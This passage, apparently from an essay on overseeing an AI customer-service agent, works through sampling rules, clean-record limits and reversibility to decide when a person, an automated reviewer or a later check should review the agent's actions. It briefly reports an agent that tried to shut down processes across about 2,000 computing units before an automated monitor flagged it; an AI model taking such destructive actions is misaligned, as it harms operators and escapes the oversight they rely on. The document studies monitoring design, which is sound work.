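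share checked = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

Here f is the sampling share, i is the number of good outputs required and p is the fault rate. Staff would check about 6% of a prompt's outputs if its fault rate is 0.2%, 28% if it is 2%, and 90% if it is 5%. Because the rule increases review as the fault rate rises, nobody has to decide which prompts need more of it.

But several prompts can fail at once. If a model update damaged ten of the retailer's prompts, the rule would send up to 2,500 outputs a day to a team that can review 500. The retailer would then have to pause some of those prompts or return all ten to the previous model.

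A tired reviewer can also create a good record by approving everything, and the rule would then reduce review. The record should therefore come from careful audits and planted cases, and review should not be reduced if the score on the planted cases is low.

### What a good record can't show

If 0.2% of actions are harmful, 100 actions in a row will all be harmless 82% of the time. If 0.4% are harmful, this still happens 67% of the time. A prompt can therefore qualify for lighter review without being safe. The 1989 standard describes a similar limit for its plans, which suit acceptable defect rates of 0.01% or more but do not work for rates measured in parts per million.

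When the possible loss is very large, no realistic record is long enough to justify skipping review. Reviewing a database deletion that could cost $10 million pays whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in four million, as calculated earlier. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that level, the retailer would need about 12 million deletions without a harmful one. Hundreds of clean results from the random audits described above cannot rule out much higher risks.

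*MIL-STD-1916* requires manufacturers to use an automated check or a fail-safe process for each feature whose failure would be critical, and uses sampling to verify that the check works. The retailer could apply this to refunds by having software compare the account number on every payment with the order record. Staff would audit the software's decisions, and the comparison would continue even after a long clean record.

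A record is also a poor guide when conditions change. Unlike factory parts, customers adapt to inspection. Those who discover that the agent accepts a certain false story will use it again and tell others, so the harm rate can jump even though the prompt and model are the same.

### Choosing a person, a model or a later check

Whether an error can be put right determines how much is gained by checking beforehand. Holding an action is better than checking it afterwards when

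p·c·U > cost of the delay

where p and c are the chance of harm and the catch rate, as before, and U is the part of the loss that the company could not recover later. Suppose the retailer can recover $700 of a $1,000 loss if it finds the error the next day. For a flagged action with a 3.5% chance of harm, holding it prevents about $8 more harm than a later check. That is probably worth a short wait. For an average action the difference is 48 cents, and many customers would rather have their answer now.

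Human review can also take too long. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of its computing system, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the agent could carry on in the meantime, a person who had to wake up and read the request would be too late. The automated reviewer can block the action first and let a person decide whether to release it, provided a wrong block does little damage.

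If software can verify the answer, as with the account numbers, neither a person nor a model should have to judge it. People are more useful where the answer depends on information outside the system. An automated reviewer suits frequent judgements where mistakes cause small losses, as long as a company can later check a sample to find out how often the reviewer was right.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Possible loss | Suitable check |
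| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine delivery update | Yes, with a correction | Small | Comparison with the carrier's record, then random audits |
| $30 goodwill credit | Partly | Small, unless repeated | Automated reviewer, with a limit on the daily total |
| Address change | Until the parcel leaves | Moderate | Confirmation from the customer, then a check before dispatch |
| Refund to a different card | Rarely | Large | Fixed rule that holds it for a person |
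| Deletion of the customer database | Only from a backup | Very large | A person every time, with no direct access for the agent |

Reid and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a software company's technology chief argues that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, and that the bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. A supervisor who approves large refunds might meet that standard even if they refuse very few, as long as they read each request and have the authority to refuse it.
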